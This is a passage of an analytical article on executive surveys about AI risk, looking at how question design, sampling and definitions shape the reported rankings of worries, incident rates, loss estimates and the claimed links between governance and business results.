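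Concern about inaccuracy has risen recently. In the first wave of the trust survey, 60% of respondents considered it a relevant risk, level with privacy and behind cybersecurity and compliance. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes that sample as more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points between two random samples of these sizes. The 14-point increase for inaccuracy is well above that, while the increase for cybersecurity, from 66% to 72%, is only just above it. Neither sample was random, though, so a change in the mix of respondents could also have moved the figures.

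The top risk on Gartner's list of emerging risks changes quickly. Low economic growth led in the third quarter of 2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 184 people. Information integrity led in the first quarter of 2026, a risk that Gartner (2026) attributed to the spread of AI-enabled decisions and uncertainty about transparency rules. AI discovery of vulnerabilities entered the list in first place in the second quarter, in a survey of 316 people by Gartner (2026). By the third quarter, information integrity had left the top five. Because Gartner asks about emerging risks, respondents may stop naming a risk once they are used to it, so the drop doesn't show that company information had become reliable.

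### How the list of answers changes the order

How risks rank in a survey depends heavily on the list executives choose from. In an invented example, a firm asks 100 executives to tick every AI risk that concerns them. Security ranks first with 60 ticks, followed by inaccuracy with 50, legal risk with 35 and reputation with 30.

Now the firm splits security into hacking and fraud. Of the 60 people who worry about security, 25 worry only about hacking, 20 only about fraud, and 15 about both. Hacking gets 40 ticks and fraud gets 35, so inaccuracy ranks first with 50.

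The firm then also merges legal risk and reputation into one item. Ten people had ticked both, so the merged item gets 35 + 30 − 10 = 55 ticks, the most of any item. If the firm instead keeps its original four items but lets each person choose only one, inaccuracy might come first again, because many people who worry about security don't consider it their greatest worry.

| Form of the question | Result among the same 100 executives |
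|---|---|
| Four items, tick all that apply | Security 60, inaccuracy 50, legal 35, reputation 30 |
| Security split in two | Inaccuracy 50, hacking 40, fraud 35, legal 35, reputation 30 |
| Security split, legal and reputation merged | Legal or reputational 55, inaccuracy 50, hacking 40, fraud 35 |
| Four items, choose one | Inaccuracy 35, security 25, legal 22, reputation 18 |

Nobody has changed their mind at any point, yet the firm could truthfully publish three different headlines.

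Surveys group risks differently, which can affect how high each risk ranks. McKinsey's trust survey lists reputation separately, and it ranked seventh, chosen by 37% of respondents. Gallagher's survey combines reputation with legal risk, and the combined item reached 56%, one percentage point behind the top risk. A reader of Gallagher's ranking could easily conclude that reputation alone is among executives' greatest worries about AI.

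Deloitte's leading item, at 73%, combines privacy and security, which McKinsey lists separately at 54% and 72%. Deloitte's figure is unsurprising, since merging McKinsey's two items would have given at least 72%, because everyone who ticked cybersecurity would have ticked the combined item. But the grouping of risks doesn't explain every difference. Deloitte also merges legal, intellectual property and compliance risks, and got 50%, although compliance alone reached 63% in McKinsey's survey. The wording of the question probably explains some of that gap, because it is easier to call a risk relevant than to name it as one of your organisation's main concerns.

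Lists of risks also vary within a firm. The trust survey has one item for cybersecurity. The list that Tinkoff and colleagues published seven months after the survey's fieldwork has two, one for social engineering (tricking staff) and one for technical vulnerabilities. The later list also leaves out "resource misuse", so both lists have fifteen items.

PwC increased the number of cyber threats that respondents could choose, which makes its results hard to compare across years. In the survey for PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, the previous edition, leaders ranked their top three. PwC Ireland's *Digital Trust Insights Survey 2026* gives the worldwide results as 33% for cloud threats and 27% for breaches at outside suppliers. A year later the shares were 40% and 34%, but respondents were now choosing a top five, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data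 poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*. If the list of threats stays the same length, allowing five choices instead of three raises the average threat's share by two thirds. An increase of that size would have taken cloud threats from 33% to 55%, so their actual share of 40% suggests that they fell relative to other threats.

### From worry to action

McKinsey's trust survey asked which risks organisations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The table covers the nine risks that respondents most often called relevant. The last column shows the gap in the survey's first wave.

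| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in points | Gap a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 13 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 13 |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 14 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 19 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | New item |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 14 |
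| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 14 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 5 |

In the second-wave figures that Stanford HAI published, the gap is widest for AI systems that act in ways nobody intended, followed by explainability. McKinsey writes that the gap is especially pronounced for intellectual property and privacy, which fits the first wave, when intellectual property had the widest gap, but not the second. The second-wave result is more worrying than McKinsey's description suggests, because companies are giving AI agents more freedom to act. In Deloitte's survey, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them.

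The gap for intellectual property shrank by eight points in a year, mostly because fewer respondents considered the risk relevant. That share fell from 57% to 51%, while the share mitigating the risk rose only from 38% to 40%. The gaps in the table can therefore narrow even if no more companies mitigate the risks.

Each gap is also the minimum share of organisations that see a risk but do nothing to reduce it. If 44% consider unintended actions relevant and 29% work to prevent them, that share is at least 15%. It is higher if some organisations mitigate the risk even though their respondent didn't consider it relevant. Doing nothing is sometimes sensible, though, for example when the controls would cost more than the likely damage.

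McKinsey's larger survey of AI use, which was open from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants, asked only about mitigation. Tinkoff and colleagues compare 1,429 respondents with 92 "high performers", who say their organisation gets significant value from AI and attribute at least 5% of its operating profit to AI. The high performers report working on more risks, and the difference is especially large for the exploitation of technical vulnerabilities and for unauthorised or unintended actions. They are also more than three times as likely to use agents on a large scale in most business functions, so they have more agents to control. With only 92 people in the group, its percentages could be off by about ten points by chance.

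No risk on the list drew more than 56% in either group, well below the 71% who were mitigating inaccuracy in the trust survey. Much of this difference is probably due to who was surveyed. The trust survey went to people who work on AI governance or investment, while the larger survey included employees at all levels, many of whom may not know what controls their company has. The governance specialists know more about those controls, but they are also reporting on their own work.

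Over a longer period, mitigation appears to have spread. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), the average respondent's organisation was working to mitigate four AI risks in 2025, compared with two in 2022. But such averages depend on how many risks a survey lists. In the trust survey, the average number of mitigated risks per respondent, calculated by adding up the shares for all items, rose from 3.6 in the first wave to 4.2 in the second. Almost all of this increase came from lengthening the list from thirteen items to fifteen. Without the two additions, the second-wave average was 3.7.

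Questions about specific measures usually get lower figures than questions about mitigation in general. An executive whose company has only run a training course can honestly tick "actively mitigating", but would find it harder to claim a written incident plan that doesn't exist. In Gallagher's survey, 93% of businesses said they understood AI risks quite or very well, but fewer than half had a risk management framework for AI, had assessed its ethical impact, or had a plan for responding to AI incidents. Deloitte found that 30% of companies considered themselves highly prepared in risk and governance, up six points from a year before. PwC asked about seven data protection measures. The average company had put three in place throughout the organisation, and only 5% had all seven, down from 7% a year earlier.

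Companies are also changing how they record AI risk. Pogorelec cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and audit leaders about their risk registers, the internal lists companies use to track risks. The share that recorded AI only as a separate risk fell from 36% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, when 54% had a separate entry for AI and also mentioned it under other risks. Listing AI both ways makes sense because an AI failure can fall under several headings, although recording a risk doesn't by itself reduce it.

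### Executives and consumers

All five rankings come from people who work for, run or advise organisations. EY (2025) compared the answers of 975 top executives in 21 countries with those of 15,060 consumers in 15 countries, whom it had surveyed separately. It surveyed the executives in March and April 2025 for the first wave of its responsible AI survey. They all had some responsibility for AI, and their companies each had more than $1 billion in yearly revenue.

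The executives were on average about half as worried as consumers. For example, 58% of consumers but only 23% of executives were concerned that organisations would fail to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI. The figures for breaches of AI policies and regulations were 52% and 23%. Chief executives were more worried than their colleagues. Average concern across EY's principles of responsible AI was 53% among consumers, 38% among chief executives, and between 23% and 28% in the other senior roles.

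Most executives didn't know about this difference, since 63% thought their views on AI were well aligned with those of consumers. The figure was 71% at companies that said they had fully integrated AI, compared with 51% at companies still integrating it. Yet the worries of executives in the second group were closer to the public's.

EY's *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge* suggests that executives may be overconfident, or that companies have good safeguards but don't tell their customers about them. Both explanations suit EY, which sells advice on responsible AI. A simpler possibility is that executives and consumers had different companies in mind. An executive may think of their own employer, whose controls they know, while a consumer may think of every company that uses AI, including the worst. The surveys also covered different sets of countries, which could explain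 part of the gap.

However, better knowledge of the controls doesn't fully explain the executives' calm. Chief executives worried more than their colleagues, and only 18% of them said their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with an average of 33% for all the executives. If the chief executives are right, some of their colleagues are calm because they overestimate the controls.

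Consumers also worried considerably more than executives about harms to society, such as AI-generated misinformation, the use of AI to manipulate people, and the effects on vulnerable groups. The two groups agreed most closely about job losses, which neither considered a major concern.

These differences affect how to interpret the low ranking of ethical risks in the business surveys. An executive who ticks "inaccuracy" may be thinking of a refund, a lost customer or a bad management decision. For a customer, the harm is acting on the wrong answer. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment program might well put fairness first, but none of the five firms surveyed job applicants. Their rankings mainly measure how executives see AI's risks to their own companies.

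## What companies say has gone wrong, and what it cost them

Estimates of the share of companies harmed by AI range from 8% to 99% in surveys published within about a year of each other. McKinsey published the lowest figure and EY the highest, but each firm also has a second survey with a result much closer to the middle.

### Six surveys and their results

The 8% comes from McKinsey's trust survey, whose respondents considered inaccuracy and cybersecurity the most relevant risks. According to McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI-related incident was roughly the same as the year before. A few months earlier, between 25 June and 29 July, McKinsey had run the 2025 round of its larger survey on AI use. Of the 1,993 participants, 1,753 worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among respondents at organisations using AI, 51% reported at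 least one negative consequence, and 30% reported one caused by inaccuracy.

In the summer of 2025, 99% of the top executives EY surveyed reported financial losses from AI-related risks. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a survey of 202 leaders at large US companies, only 36% of whom reported an AI incident that had caused material harm.

BSI, the British Standards Institution, writes technical standards and sells certification and training. *Human by Design* (BSI, 2026) says that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the last year, a figure from a separate BSI study of what such failures cost. The 75% is probably based on a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors, which the report also describes. In addition, 80% of executives told IBM that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management.

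| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, trust survey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations, through people who work on AI governance, risk or investment | An AI-related incident | – | About 8% |
| EY, published September 2026 | 202 leaders at large US companies | An AI incident that caused material harm | – | 36% |
| McKinsey, survey on AI use, June to July 2025 | Employees at all levels, in organisations that use AI | At least one negative consequence | – | 51% |
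| BSI, published October 2026 | Probably the 1,287 business leaders in nine markets | An AI failure | Past year | 75% |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An AI-related incident that reached the board or top management | Past year | 80% |
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 top executives in 21 countries, at companies with revenue above $1 billion | A financial loss from AI-related risks | – | 99% |

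An invented example shows why the definition of harm matters. An insurer's AI tool misreads 300 claims. Staff notice after two days and spend $40,000 worth of their time correcting the payments. No customer complains, and the chief operating officer hears about it at a weekly meeting.

An executive at this insurer could report a negative consequence to McKinsey, a failure to BSI and a financial loss to EY in 2025. The case would also count in IBM's survey, because a top manager heard about it. It would not count in EY's 2026 survey, because $40,000 is not material to a large insurer. McKinsey's report on its trust survey doesn't define "incident", so whether the case counted as one would depend on how the insurer uses the word.

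### Differences in wording

McKinsey's two results are the easiest to compare, since the same firm collected them about half a year apart. Inaccuracy alone had caused a "negative consequence" for 30% of respondents to the other survey, nearly four times the share that reported any incident in the trust survey. Many of the specialists who answered the trust survey probably think of an incident as something that a colleague has logged and investigated, but a negative consequence can be much smaller. Many of the inaccuracy cases were presumably mistakes that somebody corrected without logging them.

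McKinsey also reported the negative consequences by type of risk, so respondents presumably chose from a list. Someone who can't think of a problem when asked whether anything has gone wrong may remember one on seeing "intellectual property" in a list.

A list raises the total in another way too, because a company needs only one item on it to count as harmed. In EY's 2025 survey, the three most common harms affected 57%, 55% and 53% of companies. If the three were unrelated, the share of companies with at least one of them would be

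1 − (0.43 × 0.45 × 0.47) = 91%.

Adding a few more harms to the list could bring the total close to 99%, even if no single harm affected much more than half of the companies. In practice, a company with one of these problems is probably more likely to have the others, which would lower the total.

BSI's results from two successive years also differ widely. BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) presents two polls of more than 850 senior leaders, taken six months apart. insideHPC's *Study* (2025) covers the same research, in which 32% felt that AI had been a source of risk or weakness. A year later, 75% reported an AI failure. Some of the increase may be real, because companies were using more AI by then. But the 2025 question was about AI's effect on the business, while a single failure was enough for a yes in 2026. A leader whose company has had several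 AI failures may still consider AI a strength overall.

"Failure" is also a broad word. Unless the questionnaire narrowed it, an executive could have counted an abandoned trial project as well as a leak of customer data.

### Differences in period and company size

BSI and IBM asked about the past year. McKinsey's trust report gives no period for its 8%, and EY gives none for the losses in its 2025 survey. Respondents will remember more cases if the question sets no time limit.

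But a longer period can't reconcile McKinsey's two figures. If 8% of organisations had an incident each year, and each year were independent of the last, 22% (1 − 0.92³) would have had at least one after three years. Reaching 51% would take almost nine years, and generative AI tools had been in wide use for only about three.

Company size probably matters more. A large company has more AI systems that can fail. If each system had a 5% chance of causing harm in a year, a company with 10 systems would have a 40% chance of at least one harmful failure, and one with 50 systems would have a 92% chance. The larger company would look much worse in a survey, even though its systems were just as reliable.

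All the companies in EY's 2025 survey had more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. McKinsey's survey on AI use includes many smaller ones, and only 36% of respondents in the 2026 round worked for organisations that large. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that 54% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones.

The threshold is the more likely reason for the difference between EY's two results. Company size can't explain it, because both surveys covered large companies. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $100 million a year, so a $1 million loss would be 1% of its profit, which many executives would not call material. So 64% of large companies could have lost more than $1 million, as EY reported in 2025, while only 36% have had an incident with material harm.

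The 2026 figure is less precise because the sample was smaller. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of six to seven percentage points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 63 points.

### When an incident reaches the top

IBM's threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it counted incidents that reached the "C-suite" as well as those that reached the board. The C-suite is the group of managers with "chief" in their title, such as the chief information officer. If a chief information officer took part in IBM's survey of senior executives, every incident that person knew about had already reached the C-suite.

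Reporting rules also affect which problems a company's leaders hear about. In IBM's survey, 26% of executives said their organisation had a board committee dedicated to AI. Such a committee may receive a regular list of everything that has gone wrong, including minor errors.

IBM gives four examples of an AI-related incident: an AI agent failure, exposed data, a wrong decision driven by AI, and a security breach of an AI system. Only 35% of respondents said they were running agents in production, so in most of their organisations an agent could have failed only during a trial. Wrong decisions are probably the most common of the four, since almost any use of AI can lead to one.

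It is also unclear how the leaders BSI polled knew that a failure had happened. In BSI's poll, 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). If the 75% comes from the same respondents, at least 28% of businesses had a failure but no such process. Their leaders may have answered from memory or from what colleagues had told them.

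### What wording and size don't explain

EY's figure for financial losses (99%) is higher than McKinsey's figure for negative consequences (51%). Every financial loss is a negative consequence, but many negative consequences cause no measurable financial loss. EY's figure therefore could not have been higher if the two firms had put their questions to the same companies in the same way.

Differences in company size could explain the whole gap only in an extreme case. Suppose that 36% of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, as in 2026, and that all of them reported a negative consequence. The overall result would then be 51% only if about 23% of respondents at smaller organisations reported one. Such a sharp divide is possible but unlikely, since small companies use many of the same AI products as large ones. A breakdown of the 51% by company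 size would show whether it exists.

The wording of EY's question may have led people to report a loss, but neither EY's article on the survey nor its press release gives that wording. The article compares companies that lost "US$1 million or less" with companies that lost more than $10 million. An executive who thought AI had probably cost the company something, but had no figure, could easily have chosen the lowest amount offered. Some respondents must have been able to report no loss, because 1% did, but many of the others may have had losses that were trivial or uncertain.

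The tenfold difference between IBM's 80% and the 8% in McKinsey's trust survey is just as hard to explain. IBM counted only incidents that reached the top of the organisation, which should have made its figure lower. IBM surveyed different countries eight or nine months later, but McKinsey had found no increase over the previous year. Most likely, IBM's respondents were thinking of wrong decisions and agent failures, while McKinsey's had something rarer and more formal in mind. Confirming this would require a survey that asked the same people both questions.

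The low incident rate also weakens McKinsey's conclusion about how organisations handle incidents. Almost 60% of respondents who had experienced one described their organisation's response as satisfactory or worse, and McKinsey concludes that confidence has declined. But only 40 of the 500 organisations (8%) reported an incident, so the finding depends on about 24 answers. With 40 respondents, chance alone could move the figure by 15 points in either direction. Grouping "satisfactory" with the negative answers may also make the result look worse than it is, since some who chose it presumably thought the response was good enough.

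McKinsey's 2026 survey report on AI use gives no figure for negative consequences, so it doesn't show whether the 51% has risen or fallen. Tinkoff and colleagues report only the risks that organisations are working to reduce and the strains people feel when using AI at work, such as stress, mental fatigue or being overwhelmed by the amount AI produces. Among middle managers and employees without managerial duties, 47% had experienced at least one of these strains, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. This result doesn't support the idea that EY's figure is high because senior people notice more problems, though it measures harm to workers, and executives may know more than junior employees about harm to the company.

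### EY's loss estimate

EY carried out its 2025 survey online and anonymously. All 975 respondents were top executives with some responsibility for AI, and their companies came from all major sectors. The press release contradicts itself on two details, though neither difference would change the results much. The main text says EY gathered the answers in August and September from people in 11 roles, while the note on method says July and August and 10 roles.

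In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported losses, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY estimated an average loss of $4.4 million for companies that had experienced risks. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the total for the whole sample at $4.3 billion.

The total is the average loss multiplied by the number of executives (975 × $4.4 million = $4.29 billion), so it adds no separate evidence. It also counts each executive as a different company, so a loss reported by two colleagues would be included twice. The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gives the combined losses as $4.4 billion, perhaps through a mix-up with the $4.4 million average.

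The average loss is small for companies of this size. It is 0.44% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $1 billion, and a smaller share at a bigger one. The total of $4.3 billion is spread over companies whose combined revenue must be more than $960 billion, if each executive represents a different company.

Losses also varied widely between companies. About a third of those that reported a loss put it at $1 million or less. If those losses averaged $500,000, the rest must have averaged about $6.5 million for the overall average to be $4.4 million.

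### How to calculate an average from bands

Executives rarely know exactly how much their company's AI problems cost, so survey firms usually ask them to choose from a list of ranges. EY seems to have done this too, because it compares companies that lost up to $1 million with those that lost more than $10 million. To calculate an average, an analyst has to assign a single value to each range. The midpoint is a natural choice, but the range above $10 million has no midpoint because it has no upper limit.

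In an invented survey, 100 companies report these losses:

| Band | Companies | Value per company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or less | 36 | $0.5 million | $18 million |
| Over $1 million, up to $5 million | 36 | $3 million | $108 million |
| Over $5 million, up to $10 million | 18 | $7.5 million | $135 million |
| Over $10 million | 10 | ? | ? |

The first three bands add up to $261 million. The average for all 100 companies depends on what the analyst assumes about the other ten:

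| Value for each loss over $10 million | Sum for the top band | Average for all 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | $3.6 million |
| $15 million | $150 million | $4.1 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $4.6 million |
| $50 million | $500 million | $7.6 million |

The average more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the 100 companies' answers are the same in every row. A tenth of the companies are in the top band, so each extra $10 million in the value assigned to that band adds $1 million to the average.

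The lowest band hardly affects the average. If its 36 companies had lost $100,000 each instead of $500,000, the average would fall by only $144,000. But if half of them had actually lost nothing, the share of companies with any loss would drop from 100% to 82%. EY's finding that 99% of companies had losses may therefore depend on how executives with small or doubtful losses answered. Its average loss of $4.4 million depends mostly on a few companies with very large losses.

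The median, the loss of the company in the middle of the ranking, would be more stable. In the invented survey, it lies between $1 million and $5 million whatever value the analyst gives the top band. In EY's sample, 64% of companies lost more than $1 million, so the median loss was also above $1 million, but EY's results don't show how far above.

EY calls its average a conservative estimate. If EY gave the top band a low value, the true average could well be higher. But a cautious calculation does not correct the executives' answers, so if they overestimated their losses or included costs that were not really losses, the average would still be too high.

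### What counts as a loss

The most common harms reported in EY's survey were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), negative effects on sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Problems with explainability, legal liability and damage to reputation were less common.

This order differs from the order of executives' worries. In McKinsey's trust survey, only 30% of respondents considered fairness a relevant risk, but more than half of EY's respondents said biased outputs had already hurt their company. Inaccuracy, the top risk in the trust survey, is not among EY's three most common harms, so it either affected fewer than 53% of companies or was not on EY's list. McKinsey's results are more consistent with one another, since 30% of respondents in its 2025 survey on AI use reported a negative consequence from inaccuracy.

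None of EY's three most common harms necessarily costs money. A company that breaks a rule may have to pay a fine, but it may also find the problem on its own and change a procedure. In the summer of 2025, there were few fines to pay under AI-specific laws. China and some other places already had such laws, but much of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply. According to IBM, the Act's obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027. IBM also found that 41% of executives in the EU were speeding up investment in governance to prepare for them.

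Some of EY's respondents may have been thinking of older laws that also apply to AI, such as those on data protection. Others may have counted what they spent on lawyers and software to prepare for new rules, which most accountants would call a cost of doing business. The lower figure for legal liability suggests that many cases of non-compliance never led to a claim against the company.

Missing a sustainability goal affects a company's accounts less directly. AI systems use a lot of electricity, so a company that adopts them may miss its target for cutting emissions. If its emissions rise by 20,000 tonnes, for example, and it offsets them with carbon credits at $15 a tonne, the credits cost $300,000. The company could have predicted this expense, like its electricity bill, when it decided to use AI. If it buys no credits and misses the target, it may lose nothing.

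Biased outputs can be very expensive or almost free, depending on when somebody notices them. In an invented example, a bank tests a new lending model and finds that it treats some applicants unfairly. The bank spends $400,000 on retraining the model and $100,000 on legal advice, and it launches the product three months late, which costs it $2 million in expected profit. No applicant has been harmed, because the model was never in use. The bank's executives could still give EY very different answers:

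| What the executive counts | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Only compensation and fines | $0 |
| Legal advice as well | $100,000 |
| The cost of retraining too | $500,000 |
| Everything, including the delay | $2.5 million |

Only the last answer would put the bank among the 64% with losses above $1 million. An executive might call the episode a success, since the bank's tests worked.

Disappointing investments raise the same difficulty. In EY's survey, 79% of respondents said AI had improved efficiency and productivity, but only 48% reported cost savings. A respondent whose company spent $5 million on an AI system that never paid for itself might well report a $5 million loss, even though the system had not malfunctioned and nobody had broken a rule. If AI saved a company $20 million and caused $4 million in damage, an executive could report a $4 million loss, or no loss because the company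 was better off overall.

Companies have no standard method for making these decisions. *Mapping the unknown* describes a preliminary framework for assessing the nature, scope and cost of AI incidents, which Oxford Economics drafted with the technology company HCLTech. The framework focuses on US financial services, although Oxford Economics says others could adapt it. A lack of data prompted the work. Investors and institutions struggle to put a figure on AI risk, and public databases of incidents rely partly on volunteers and describe events inconsistently.

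Most executives in IBM's survey had no formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in AI governance could cost their organisation. Past losses may be easier to add up, but staff time, delays and lost customers seldom appear in the accounts under "AI", so someone has to decide which of them AI caused. EY's 975 executives probably decided this in many different ways, and most had only the time it takes to fill in an online questionnaire.

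## Whether companies with more AI governance do better

Several of the firms that ask companies about AI failures also argue that responsible AI improves business results. In their surveys, companies with more controls on AI tend to report higher revenue, lower costs and fewer problems. Most of these links are too strong to be due to chance, but none of the surveys shows that the controls caused the better results.

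### What the firms claim

In the survey behind its loss estimate, EY also asked the 975 executives which of ten responsible AI measures their companies had adopted. In its October 2025 release, EY reports that respondents with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to see revenue growth and 65% more likely to see cost savings.

Both figures are ratios, which makes the differences look larger than they are. Overall, 54% of respondents reported revenue growth and 48% reported cost savings. The average company had adopted seven of the ten measures. If 70% of companies therefore had real-time monitoring, about 58% of respondents with monitoring and 44% of those without it would have reported revenue growth, and about 54% and 33% would have reported cost savings.

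EY also found that companies with defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without them. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks reported having an average of 4.5 out of ten correct controls, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less.

In its trust survey, McKinsey found that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI. They also had higher "maturity" scores, McKinsey's ratings of how developed their responsible AI practices are. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on the four-level scale, against 1.8 for those without one. Only the profit result concerns business performance, and the maturity results are nearly circular because the score partly measures governance.

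Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, based on answers from 950 business leaders in February and March 2026, compares companies by how far they have integrated AI. Of the leaders whose companies had fully integrated AI, 58% reported AI-driven revenue growth, compared with 15% of those whose companies were still piloting it. In the fully integrated group, 74% were very confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, compared with 7% in the piloting group.

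The survey of 1,754 leaders by EY and Oxford Economics covered controls over AI agents. EY uses the term "agentic chain of control" for the ability to monitor most or all of a company's agents, detect their errors and recover from them. According to EconoTimes, 64% of respondents with these controls named time or cost savings on individual tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the others. Only 6% of respondents, about 105 people, had the controls, but the gap of 25 percentage points is still much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

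The title of EY's release on that survey refers to "greater savings", which this result doesn't show. A company can call savings a leading benefit and still have saved less than one that ranks another benefit higher.

### From correlation to advice

The firms move quickly from these links to recommendations. EY's release describes responsible AI as "correlated" with performance. In its longer article, EY calls responsible AI a performance lever, adds that "the latest data proves it", and advises companies to adopt more of it. McKinsey concludes that investment in responsible AI is a "key enabler" of lasting value. The argument behind such advice needs five premises:

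1. Companies that report more governance also report better results.
2. These reports are accurate.
3. Nothing else, such as a company's size, explains both the governance and the results.
4. The governance came before the results.
5. Another company that adopted the same measures would gain more than it spent.

The surveys directly support only the first.

### Company size, wealth and sector

Large companies can more easily afford governance, and they also use AI more. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, compared with 22% of smaller ones. A company that uses AI in more places has more chances to save money with it.

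Suppose a firm surveys 100 companies with about $50 billion in revenue each and 100 with about $2 billion each, and that monitoring has no effect on savings. With or without monitoring, 60% of the larger companies and 25% of the smaller ones report savings.

| Companies | With monitoring | Of these, report savings | Without monitoring | Of these, report savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 larger | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
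| 100 smaller | 20 | 5 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 53 (53%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

The firm could truthfully say that companies with monitoring are 66% more likely to report savings (53 ÷ 32 = 1.66), which is almost exactly EY's figure. But the link would disappear if the firm compared companies of the same size.

But the example depends on very large differences between the two groups. If 75% of the larger companies had monitoring and 55% reported savings, compared with 60% and 40% of the smaller ones, companies with monitoring would be only about 6% more likely to report savings than those without it. All of EY's respondents worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which further limits the effect of size. Size alone probably doesn't explain EY's 65%, though it could explain part of it.

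Wealth and willingness to spend may also matter. Outsourcing Today's *EY: AI investments surge, but agentic AI understanding and adoption lag behind* covers a US survey in which EY compared companies by their AI budgets. Companies that put at least 5% of their total budget into AI more often reported gains in customer satisfaction (78% against 55%) and technology upgrades (82% against 62%). These gaps resemble those EY attributes to governance, but here the companies differ in AI spending.

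A company's sector can also affect both governance and results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, finds that regulation helps staff get funding for responsible AI, especially in companies with strong legal and compliance departments. Banks and healthcare companies, which are heavily regulated, are therefore likely to have more governance for reasons unrelated to its returns. In EY's survey, 74% of technology, media and telecoms companies had a committee to oversee their AI principles, compared with 61% in other industries. Technology companies may also find it easier to make money from AI.

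Researchers can adjust for such differences if they have the data. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an academic study of product managers, controls for company size and industry when it tests which workplace conditions are associated with responsible AI practices. The consulting firms' headline figures are comparisons between two groups, without such adjustments.

### Success before governance

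A link can also arise through reverse causation, where good results lead to governance. A company whose first AI projects make money has the funds and a reason to hire people to oversee the next ones. McKinsey's spending result is particularly open to this explanation. A company with $1 billion in revenue and a 10% profit margin would have to spend a quarter of its yearly profit to reach $25 million, and few would do so before AI had earned them anything.

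*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) has evidence that business success can precede AI adoption, though this evidence does not cover AI governance. The study links public companies' financial accounts to the dates when they adopted OpenAI's enterprise product. In two of the three models that covered all the companies, those with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt the product the following year. Doubling revenue per employee was associated with a small increase, about half a percentage point, in the chance of adopting in a given year.

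Grant Thornton's comparison has a related problem, because a company still piloting AI has had little chance to earn revenue from it. A gap between 15% and 58% would therefore be likely even if governance made no difference. Companies whose pilots fail may also never integrate AI fully, which would leave mostly successes in the fully integrated group. Grant Thornton writes that the groups are "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey" and that the leading companies "built governance first", but it surveyed each respondent only once, about current conditions, so it has no data on how any company changed over time or whether governance came first.

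Reverse causation can also hide a benefit. If companies install monitoring mainly after a costly mistake, those with monitoring will have worse records than those without, even if the monitoring prevents the next mistake.

### Both answers from one person

In all these surveys, the same person reports both a company's governance and its results. This can create common-source bias, a false or inflated link between two answers that arises because one person gave both. An executive who is enthusiastic about AI may describe a half-finished monitoring system as working and also credit AI with last year's growth, while a sceptical colleague may deny both.

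In a hypothetical survey, 200 executives work at identical companies, each with a half-finished monitoring system and an unclear effect on revenue. Half are enthusiasts, who answer yes to each question 80% of the time, and half are sceptics, who do so 40% of the time. On average, 120 executives will report monitoring, and 80 of them (67%) will also report growth. Of the 80 who report no monitoring, 40 (50%) will report growth. Executives who report monitoring are therefore a third more likely to report growth, about the same as EY's 34%, even though the companies are identical.

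In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI use, every management practice that McKinsey tested, from training technical staff to having a clear vision, was positively correlated with the value that respondents attributed to AI. All of these practices may work, but the same pattern would appear if respondents tended to speak well of their employers, or if good management improved both the practices and the results.

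Executives may also not know which controls their companies have or need. When EY asked respondents to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got them all right, and among chief risk officers only 11% did. This makes EY's finding about companies with more or fewer "correct controls" hard to interpret, since it relies on the same group's reports.

Nobody audited the companies, so Grant Thornton's audit figures measure respondents' confidence that they would pass an audit. Yet the firm later states that organisations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass one. If confident people are more likely both to integrate AI and to expect to pass, the figure may be weak evidence about governance.

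### Choosing among many comparisons

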